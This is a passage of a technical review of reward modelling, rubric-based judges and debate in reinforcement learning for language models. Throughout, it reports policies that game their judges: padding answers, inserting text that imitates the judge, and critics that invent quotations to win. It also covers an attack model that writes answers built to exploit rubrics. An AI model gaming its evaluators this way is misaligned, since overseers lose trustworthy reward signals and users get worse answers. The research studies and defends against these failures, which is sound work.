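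To test the theory, the researchers trained judges for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, varying how many of the training pairs came from that policy rather than other models. They used a separate reward model as the gold evaluator. They also made a perfectly accurate judge with low variance by shrinking the differences between gold scores on half the prompts. They trained the policy with RLOO, which compares the rewards of answers to the same prompt but does not divide by their standard deviation.

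| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Judge trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Judge trained on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, differences reduced | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The accurate judge whose score differences were reduced trained the policy more slowly than less accurate judges did. In the first couple of epochs, one learned judge improved gold quality faster than training directly on the gold scores. With longer training, however, the gains from a learned judge level off sooner than those from the gold scores and can reverse. High variance is not enough either. Among four public judges in another experiment, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its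 own score but not in gold quality, because it was inaccurate.

After one epoch, gold improvement correlated at 0.83 with variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. It correlated negatively with accuracy alone, partly because the comparison included the artificial judge with reduced differences.

Judges that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own tended to train policies poorly and cause reward hacking. This matters for both 2026 studies because they measured static accuracy on text that their policies had not written. The Meta team used other models' answers, and the SynthLabs team used stories by Reddit users. Low variance can slow learning, but it can't explain a collapse in quality, which requires a judge that prefers bad answers the policy can produce.

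### Errors with different effects

Accuracy also counts every error equally, although some affect training much more than others. In DPO, let Δ be how much training has raised the better answer's log-probability relative to the worse one's, compared with the reference model. If a judge picks the wrong answer, the gradient of the loss changes by

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\nabla\ell_{\text{right}}=\beta\,\nabla\Delta$$

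The size and direction of this change depend on the pair. Two equally accurate judges can therefore push the policy in different directions.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors are harmless and others help. An error has little effect if the policy almost never writes the misscored answer, which fits the earlier finding on exposure. It is also usually harmless if the answer's score stays below the policy's average score, because training still makes that answer less likely.

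A judge's error can help by keeping the policy from settling for a mediocre answer. Suppose a complete proof deserves 1, a proof with a small gap deserves 0.8 and a worthless one deserves −1. The policy writes complete proofs 1% of the time, proofs with a gap 20% of the time and worthless ones otherwise, so its average reward is −0.62. In the simplest version of their model, the push toward each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average. The push is 0.016 for the complete proof and 0.284 for the one with the gap, so the policy first learns to write proofs with gaps. If the judge wrongly scores the proof with the gap −1, the push toward it becomes slightly negative and the push toward the complete proof rises to 0.020.

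Shang and colleagues prove that accurate scores can delay a policy from learning the best answer for an arbitrarily long time if that answer starts out rare enough. The proof uses a simplified policy with exact gradients, but they saw a similar effect when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to follow two formatting instructions at once. They compared giving half credit for each instruction with giving credit only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, half credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while all-or-nothing credit led it to learn both. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. Half credit did better in some other cases.

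The researchers then tried to build a better static measure, one that ignores a ranking error if all the worse answers score below the policy's average. They tested it with 13 judges and four policies, using another reward model as the gold evaluator. The new measure usually predicted improvement in the gold evaluator's scores better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations were below 0.4 for every version of accuracy they compared, and some were negative.

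A short trial run tests a judge more directly than any of these measures, but it can miss problems that appear late, such as the deceptive answers in the Meta experiments.

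## How policies exploit rubrics, and attempts to repair them

Rubrics did not prevent reward hacking in the Meta experiments, even though the gold evaluator had written them. A rubric reward can fail in two ways. The judge may misapply a criterion, for example by giving credit for asking how long a patient's chest pain has lasted when the answer contains no such question. Or the judge may apply every criterion correctly, but the rubric omits something important, such as whether the rest of the answer is true. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these failures separately.

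The experiments used 7-billion-parameter Qwen policies trained on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, with rubrics from the RubricHub collection. In each domain, one policy was trained with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. The gold evaluator was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics to the same answers. On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% in both domains.

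### Criteria that the judge credits wrongly

The researchers compared the policy's answers every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

*N*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the judge credits criterion *k* now but did not 25 steps earlier, and *J*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the whole panel rejects that credit. For example, the judge might newly credit an answer for urging the person to get help (weight 5), asking about duration (3) and explaining possible causes (2). If the panel unanimously rejects only the credit for asking about duration, the rate is 3/(5 + 3 + 2), or 30%.

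| Domain | Weak judge, start to end | Strong judge, range |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

The rate did not trend upward with the strong judge. With the weak judge, it started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for the larger medical policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, as it did for the small one.

The rate is a ratio, so it also rises when a policy has no real improvements left to make. But the medical policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on an outside benchmark, HealthBench. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

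The panel may not grade more accurately than the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b. On about 3,200 expert-labeled criteria in each domain, gpt-oss-120b and the panel members matched the experts about equally well, with F1 scores of around 80 out of 100, compared with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes by the panel.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds:

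- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things and the judge accepts fewer. An answer might explain one possible cause of chest pain when the criterion asks for three.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge infers something that the answer never states. It might treat "this could be serious" as advice to get help promptly.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related point instead of the required one, such as a remark about how long chest pain usually lasts instead of a question about this person's pain.

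The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The researchers conclude that the errors reflect general limits of rubric grading. However, their method may have made different errors look alike, because GPT-5.4 was told to ignore the subject matter when describing each error, and a smaller model then sorted the descriptions.

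### Warning signs during training

Calling three frontier models for every criterion is expensive, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric *C* in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then measured how likely the same policy was to write those answers with and without the rubric. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token, the self-internalization gap is

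$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,C)}\big[\ell(y\mid x)-\ell(y\mid x,C)\big]$$

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has learned to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would write if it could see it. That is a demanding target, because even the untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel when its instructions included the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without the rubric.

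Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judges, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the judges' own rewards peaked at or near the end. Stopping the weak judge's medical runs when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13% in panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the judge's highest reward.

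The gap cannot reveal what the rubric omits, because it is measured against an answer that follows the rubric. With the strong judges, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though graders without the rubric judged that those policies, too, had become worse.

Another approach is to search the training log for signs of hacking. Wang and colleagues tested detectors on runs in which they had added bonuses for superficial features to a judge's reward, because they could tell when hacking began in those runs. They defined the start as the first training step where the average bonus and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature both passed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting step as the reference.

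The hacking hurt performance. Ordinary rubric training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. General benchmarks did not always show the decline. After training on detailed instructions, the self-praising policy scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained without a bonus, but it scored higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 versus 8.5).

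Their detector is a language-model agent that is given prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares answers from early and late in training, proposes a shortcut, counts how often it occurs and narrows down the step where it began. Over six runs, the best version's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in a single run. The best general coding agent's were off by a total of 198. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Each run had only one planted feature, so it also doesn't test how the agent handles several shortcuts.

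### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for omissions by having the panel compare the strong judge's medical policy with the original model, both with and without the rubrics. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

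| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality still fell with a stronger judge, but by less than with a weak one. It fell by about 1 point instead of 2.3 in medicine, and by 0.3 instead of 1.7 in science.

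The graders without rubrics still had instructions to rate qualities including conciseness and correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Some of the reversal therefore comes from the difference in instructions. The graders in both comparisons were also models, so the result doesn't show which answers doctors or patients would prefer.

The researchers attribute this to the rubrics mostly rewarding additions. A model sorted 12,956 criteria, and 90.2% of the weight was for things to include, such as facts, disclaimers and clear formatting. Only 8.6% was for things to avoid, including false statements. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

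Across checkpoints for the same prompt, meeting more inclusion criteria correlated with length (0.53) and with the number of incorrect claims (0.20), but its correlation with the share of claims that were wrong was close to zero. The policy seems to have added errors mainly by making more claims.

This evidence is correlational because the researchers did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each configuration only once. When the RubricHub team earlier added penalties to its rubrics, its HealthBench score fell, which seems to count against the explanation. But 76.1% of HealthBench's own weight is on criteria that reward including something, so the score could easily fail to reflect the benefit of a shorter, more accurate answer.

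### Criteria that reward a false answer

A rubric can also contain a wrong criterion. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks that ask for a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support. One task asks for a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence gives no such probability and reports no trials of preventing infection. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full marks on prevention for "0.0%", treating the absence of trials as proof of zero probability. An answer written to exploit this rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer saying that the evidence allowed no estimate scored 36.

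In the full test, 11 models each wrote rubrics from only the question and the evidence. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer to maximize the score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded that answer and a prepared honest one. A rubric counted as exploited if the attacking answer scored at least as high as the honest one and broke the task's certificate, a list of what the evidence does and doesn't permit. Across 150 tasks, the share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for those written by Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini.

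On the 45 hardest tasks, the attacks exploited 36% to 98% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote them. They exploited none of the rubrics that faithfully followed the certificates, but this difference is partly a product of the setup, because the certificates also determined which answers counted as dishonest. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the rate from 36% to 22% for Opus 5 and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Whether a rubric was exploitable also depended partly on chance. When Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, 27 tasks had both exploitable and unexploitable rubrics.

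The rates depend heavily on the model that checks answers against the certificates. For the same 45 rubrics, with the same attacks and scores, the exploitation rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker read the rubric, whereas a policy in training receives only rewards and would have to find such an answer by trial and error. Qin and colleagues did not train any policies, so they measured how exploitable the rubrics are without testing how often a policy would exploit them.

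### Reducing the judge's mistakes

One remedy for misapplied criteria is to have a program check as many of them as possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* does this for questions about images. If a criterion requires a particular time or number, a model extracts that value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, because it might report that value even when the answer doesn't contain it. A judge applies the remaining criteria using a written reference. It isn't given the image, because it might work out the solution from the image and credit the answer for it.

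The researchers tested the method on 1,000 deliberately bad answers. The table shows how often each setup gave undeserved credit on a single criterion.

| Setup | No final answer | Plausible but wrong | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Correct value visible | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No program check | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

All three setups judged about 95% of criteria correctly on ordinary answers, so an accuracy test on those answers would not have shown these differences. Even the full method gave undeserved credit on 18% of criteria when the answer was written to fool it.

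Across three training datasets, the method raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average on 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 when only the final answer was rewarded. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary rubric judge, so the extra gain may come from having more criteria rather than from checking them with a program. The method should help less with long explanations and proofs, where few criteria specify a value that a program can compare.

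*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the judge unchanged but randomly removes 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria from the reward at each training step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A fixed rubric rewards an easy trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, at every step, whereas dropout removes that reward whenever the trick's criterion is missing.

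The mathematics explains the intuition. Let *a*<sub>k</sub> be an answer's weighted lead over its group's average on criterion *k*. If each criterion drops out independently with probability *f*, the answer's total lead has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k a_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k a_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 6 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. With *f* at 0.5, both have an average lead of 3, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first answer and 1.2 for the second. Dropout therefore gives a noisier reward to an answer that depends on a single trick, and also to one that is better only because it urges the person to get medical help. The researchers offer this argument as motivation, not as an established mechanism.

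They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold evaluator. They tested the policies on benchmarks outside the training data. The table shows results for policies with 8 billion parameters. "Late" is the average gold score over steps 400 to 600. The last column is the share of all criteria that the judge credited but the gold evaluator rejected.

| Domain | Dropout | Peak gold score | Late gold score | Wrongly credited |
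|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the late decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the policy trained with dropout lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 for ordinary training. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a much better policy than continuing to train with dropout. But that requires detecting the peak with the gold evaluator, which cost at least 20 times as much per token as the training judge.

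Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same feature and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping near-duplicates together raised the gold score further in both domains and at all three model sizes. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers lowered the gold score, and the medical score late in training was 27.0, below that of ordinary training.

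The evidence for dropout mainly concerns the judge's mistakes, because the gold evaluator also graded with rubrics. Randomly removing criteria can't add one that the rubric lacks.

### Repairing the rubric

A rubric can also partly omit a quality by giving it too little weight. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, divide the rubric score into dimensions and find that some fall as the total rises. To correct this, they have answers compete within each dimension separately, so a dimension with many criteria cannot dominate. They also use an overall preference signal to look for dimensions that the rubric lacks. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups criteria into dimensions and requires the criteria in each to hold jointly, making it harder for an answer to offset one failure with easy points elsewhere.

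*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training by having a model write an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric but has a serious defect. In the paper's example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. If a quality judge confirms that the defect matters, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

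The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The attacks needed to be concrete, since accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing an answer. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 in one test, so the improvement did not come from longer rubrics.

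Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

| Policy | Before training | Direct rubrics | Best competing method | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |

The repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, although sometimes by only a few tenths of a point. They kept an advantage after correcting for length, which is indirect evidence of less hacking, but the researchers did not track whether the rubric score and true quality diverged during training. The same model attacks the rubric, confirms the defects and makes the repairs, so defects it can't recognize will probably remain.

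A repair made before training can't anticipate everything the policy will learn to do. Like OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu, *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) writes criteria in response to the policy's current answers, but it also trains the model that writes them. This rubric generator reads a group of answers and produces weighted yes-or-no criteria, which a frozen judge applies. Part of the generator's reward measures how well the criteria separate the answers:

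$$R_{\text{disc}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,q_k(1-q_k)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here *q*<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers that meet criterion *k*. A criterion that four of eight answers meet contributes 0.25 times its weight, and one that all eight meet contributes nothing. Reversing every verdict would leave this part of the reward unchanged, so it can't distinguish a criterion that favors good answers from one that favors bad ones. The other part therefore measures whether the same criteria correctly rank a separate set of answers whose order is already known.

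The method raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's AlpacaEval win rate from 38.5% to 67.1%, compared with 58.5% for fixed rubrics written by a 235-billion-parameter model. The policy's Arena-Hard score rose from 9.0 to 21.0, compared with 15.7 for the fixed rubrics. The policy also improved on mathematics, science and programming tests, so the gains weren't limited to scores given by a model grader. After one round of training, switching to an updated generator produced larger gains than keeping the old one on all four writing and general-request benchmarks. *EvoRubrics (2026)* updates the generator and the policy within the same training step.

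DynamicRubric can add a missing criterion if the current answers differ on it. If every answer in the group has become padded, a criterion against padding doesn't separate them, so the generator gets no separation reward for it. The frozen judge also still makes mistakes, and as in DR Tulu, erratic verdicts can make a criterion look useful. The experiments aimed to preserve differences between scores and did not measure hacking directly.

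Tencent's WeChat now answers search queries with a model trained using DynamicRubric. In a live comparison, the model increased the number of searches, the time people spent and their positive responses, but these metrics don't measure the accuracy of its answers.

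## Training with an opposing critic

In debate, a second player earns reward for finding faults in an answer, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise models stronger than themselves. For example, a judge might miss an unjustified division by *x* − *y* in a two-page proof. If a critic points to that line and to the case where *x* equals *y*, the judge has only one line to check.

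The original argument comes from complexity theory, and Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, restate it. Let *v* be a judge that can quickly check a finished debate, *p* the author's argument and *r* the critic's reply. With one exchange, *y* is the correct answer to question *x* if

$$\exists p\;\forall r:\; v(x,p,r)=y$$

In words, the author has an argument for *y* that survives every possible reply. Longer debates add more rounds of argument and reply. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to contain far harder problems than that judge could solve alone.

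This guarantee assumes perfect play and a judge that never errs. Lechner and colleagues studied debaters that must learn from the judge's verdicts. They constructed problems where the best learner makes *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but a number proportional to *d* × *k* if *k* verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, mistakes grow only about as fast as the number of wrong labels. Lechner and colleagues also found problems that debaters can learn when they cooperate but not when they oppose each other. These results describe worst cases, so they don't predict how language models will behave.

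### One round of debate

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early training experiment, debaters defended assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead let the author model choose its answer and measured whether the model became more accurate.

The same policy acts as both author and critic. As the author, it reasons privately and then writes a solution. As the critic, it reads the problem and solution and writes a short critique. A frozen judge reads the visible text and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favor the author, the author's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. A better critique that changed four of those six votes would swap the rewards.

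For each problem, the algorithm picks one turn at random, keeps the earlier turns fixed, samples several versions of the chosen turn and trains the policy on them. About half of each batch therefore trains the author and half trains the critic.

### Accuracy with and without a critic

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the AIME competition. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers to measure accuracy, and used them as a reward in only one run, for comparison.

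| Reward | Runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The paper reports a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

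The researchers tracked hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares the judge's verdicts with the truth:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=(t-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{a\,(1-a)}{p\,(1-p)}}$$

Here *t* and *f* are the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, *a* is the policy's accuracy, and *p* is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of them and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.61. If the policy learns to get 27 of the 30 wrong answers accepted, the acceptance rate rises from 72% to 90% and the coefficient falls to zero, because the judge now accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

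With the judge alone, the coefficient fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising. With the critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

This stability matters more than the two-point difference between the peaks. The researchers could find the judge-only policy's peak because they had an answer key for the held-out problems. A developer training a policy to write research reports has no such key and can't tell from the rising reward when to stop, so they could easily train well past the peak. If accuracy reaches a plateau, stopping late loses little accuracy.

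Some of the stability may come from the author changing more slowly, since the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch trained the author. Slower change could delay hacking even if the critiques were useless, and the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the critiques.

The author's behavior differed, though. Without a critic, it learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained these comments, and by 60%, almost all did. Over the run, the judge's own explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the author didn't learn to do this, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

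Tricks like this also carry over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, the policy rewarded for correct answers overfitted badly, while gains in the judge's reward still transferred fairly well to held-out problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

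The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. This made reward hacking start sooner, but adding a round in which the author rebuts the critique offset much of the damage. The judge's verdicts and the policy's accuracy held up best with the rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with no critic. The policy trained with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was almost as accurate as the one trained with the full judge and only a critique. In preliminary runs, adding a rebuttal did not help the full judge.

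The arguments were often poor. Without a rebuttal round, the critic facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely accused the author of misreading the problem. When the author could reply, it used bold type, capitals and accusations of its own.

In another test, the prompt told the author to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as in the ordinary runs. The researchers call this a mild test because a prompt is easier to overcome than a learned habit of deception.

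Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than asking it to assess one at a time. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster after the peak.

### When the critic fools the judge

In debate, the critic has as much incentive as the author to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Accuracy also collapsed, according to a post about the work by Kenton and colleagues. Limits of 50 to 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, prevented this. Even with the limits, by the end of training the critic rarely conceded, although it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. Conceding helps the author win votes, which lowers the critic's reward.

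The team replies that the critic doesn't need to be honest. Developers would deploy only the author's first answer, so the critic can be entirely one-sided, provided the author learns to write answers that withstand its objections. This works only if the judge finds objections based on real flaws more convincing than invented ones, because otherwise training doesn't reward the author for being right.

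The researchers acknowledge that the word limit also restricts what the critic can explain. A critic can point out an unjustified division in 50 words, but may need many more to explain a gap that depends on several earlier steps. They haven't found a less restrictive way to balance the game. Explaining the truth to the judge also seems hard in itself. When they trained the critic with correct labels, it learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it improved slowly at leading the judge to the correct verdict.

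Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar setup and found that hacking of the judge got worse. The table compares the two designs.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3 30B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 30B |
| Problems | Hard, with room to improve | Easier, mostly solved before training |
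| Policy's reasoning | Private, before each turn | At most 768 tokens |
| Limit on critiques | 50 to 150 words | No comparably strict limit |
| Last speaker | Critic, or author after a rebuttal | Critic |
| Author's accuracy | Rose, then held steady | Rose |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed fairly reliable | Rejected more and more correct answers |

Kenton and colleagues name the easier problems and restricted reasoning as the main differences. The word limit is another plausible cause, since their own runs failed without one. In the Wells experiments, the critic learned to attack every solution in emphatic language. In longer debates, it sometimes endorsed the solution first and condemned it in the final turn.

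The two results conflict less than they seem to. The author's accuracy rose in both studies, and in both a critic without a tight word limit learned to fool the judge. A judge that rejects most answers can still provide a useful signal if it rejects correct answers less often than incorrect ones. The Wells results come from single runs, and they can't show whether debate prevents a collapse in accuracy, because accuracy also rose without a critic.

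### Which judges benefit from a critic

A critic can also help label answers without any training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and a stronger model's answer. In the baseline, called consultancy, only that model argued for its answer. In debate, a critic could also agree or disagree with the answer.

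The table shows how much debate raised the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows how often the judge's correct verdicts in debates involved its own checking.

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in points | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 91% |
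| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Code | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three pairs that benefited, debate lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 points without making it reject many more correct answers. Reducing false positives is the more valuable improvement for training because each one rewards a flawed answer.

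Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognizing correct answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's objections instead of testing them. Because neither condition was met in these two pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later version with added mathematics problems, describes the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

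Rebuttals made no measurable difference to these labels. Kenton and colleagues saw a benefit during training, but only with a weakened judge, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Training a critic takes compute and adds a second model that can hack the judge, so a fixed critic would be better if it worked as well. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 without updating any weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. The researchers simulated stronger training by picking the solutions and critiques that did best with a weaker judge.

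On a set of hard programming problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this drop, but picking the most damaging critiques gave no clear further gain. The test covered only 28 problems across three domains, and choosing among existing texts can't reproduce a trick that a policy learns on one problem and applies to the next. In preliminary training runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic did no better than no critic.

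### Criticism that a program can check

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, removed the critic's opportunity to persuade. Their critic reads an answer and names the one criterion it most likely fails, such as a doubtful fact or an untested input. An external validator checks only that criterion. If the answer fails, the critic earns 1 and the author 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed. The aim is to reward the answer by its worst criterion:

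$$R(x,y)=\min_{c} R(x,y,c)$$

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, one of them false, so its factual precision is 0.95. A critic that picked claims at random would also give it an average reward of 0.95, but one that found the false claim 80% of the time would give it an average of 0.20.

The first test was writing eight-sentence biographies. The validator was FactScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

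| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Precision | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | None |
| Scalar reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | None |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC slightly improved precision with less than a fifth of the validator calls. FactScore also measured the final results, so errors in it would count as improvements. On the programming tests, which are a more independent check, RLAC raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on the dataset's full set of tests.

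A fixed critic worked less well than a trained one. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, precision was similar, at 0.825 with a fixed critic and 0.817 with a trained one. But the policy trained with the fixed critic learned to avoid criticism by saying less, and stated 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. In programming, the share of the fixed critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

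The method depends on the validator. When the researchers replaced its results with random labels, precision fell below that of the untrained policy. For a prose proof, the validator would have to be another judge, as in DeepSeek's meta-verification.

### Learning from a weaker critic

A critic can also help the author revise. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, have a weak model comment on a stronger model's answer. They then train the strong model to write, without the comment *f*, as it would have written with it:

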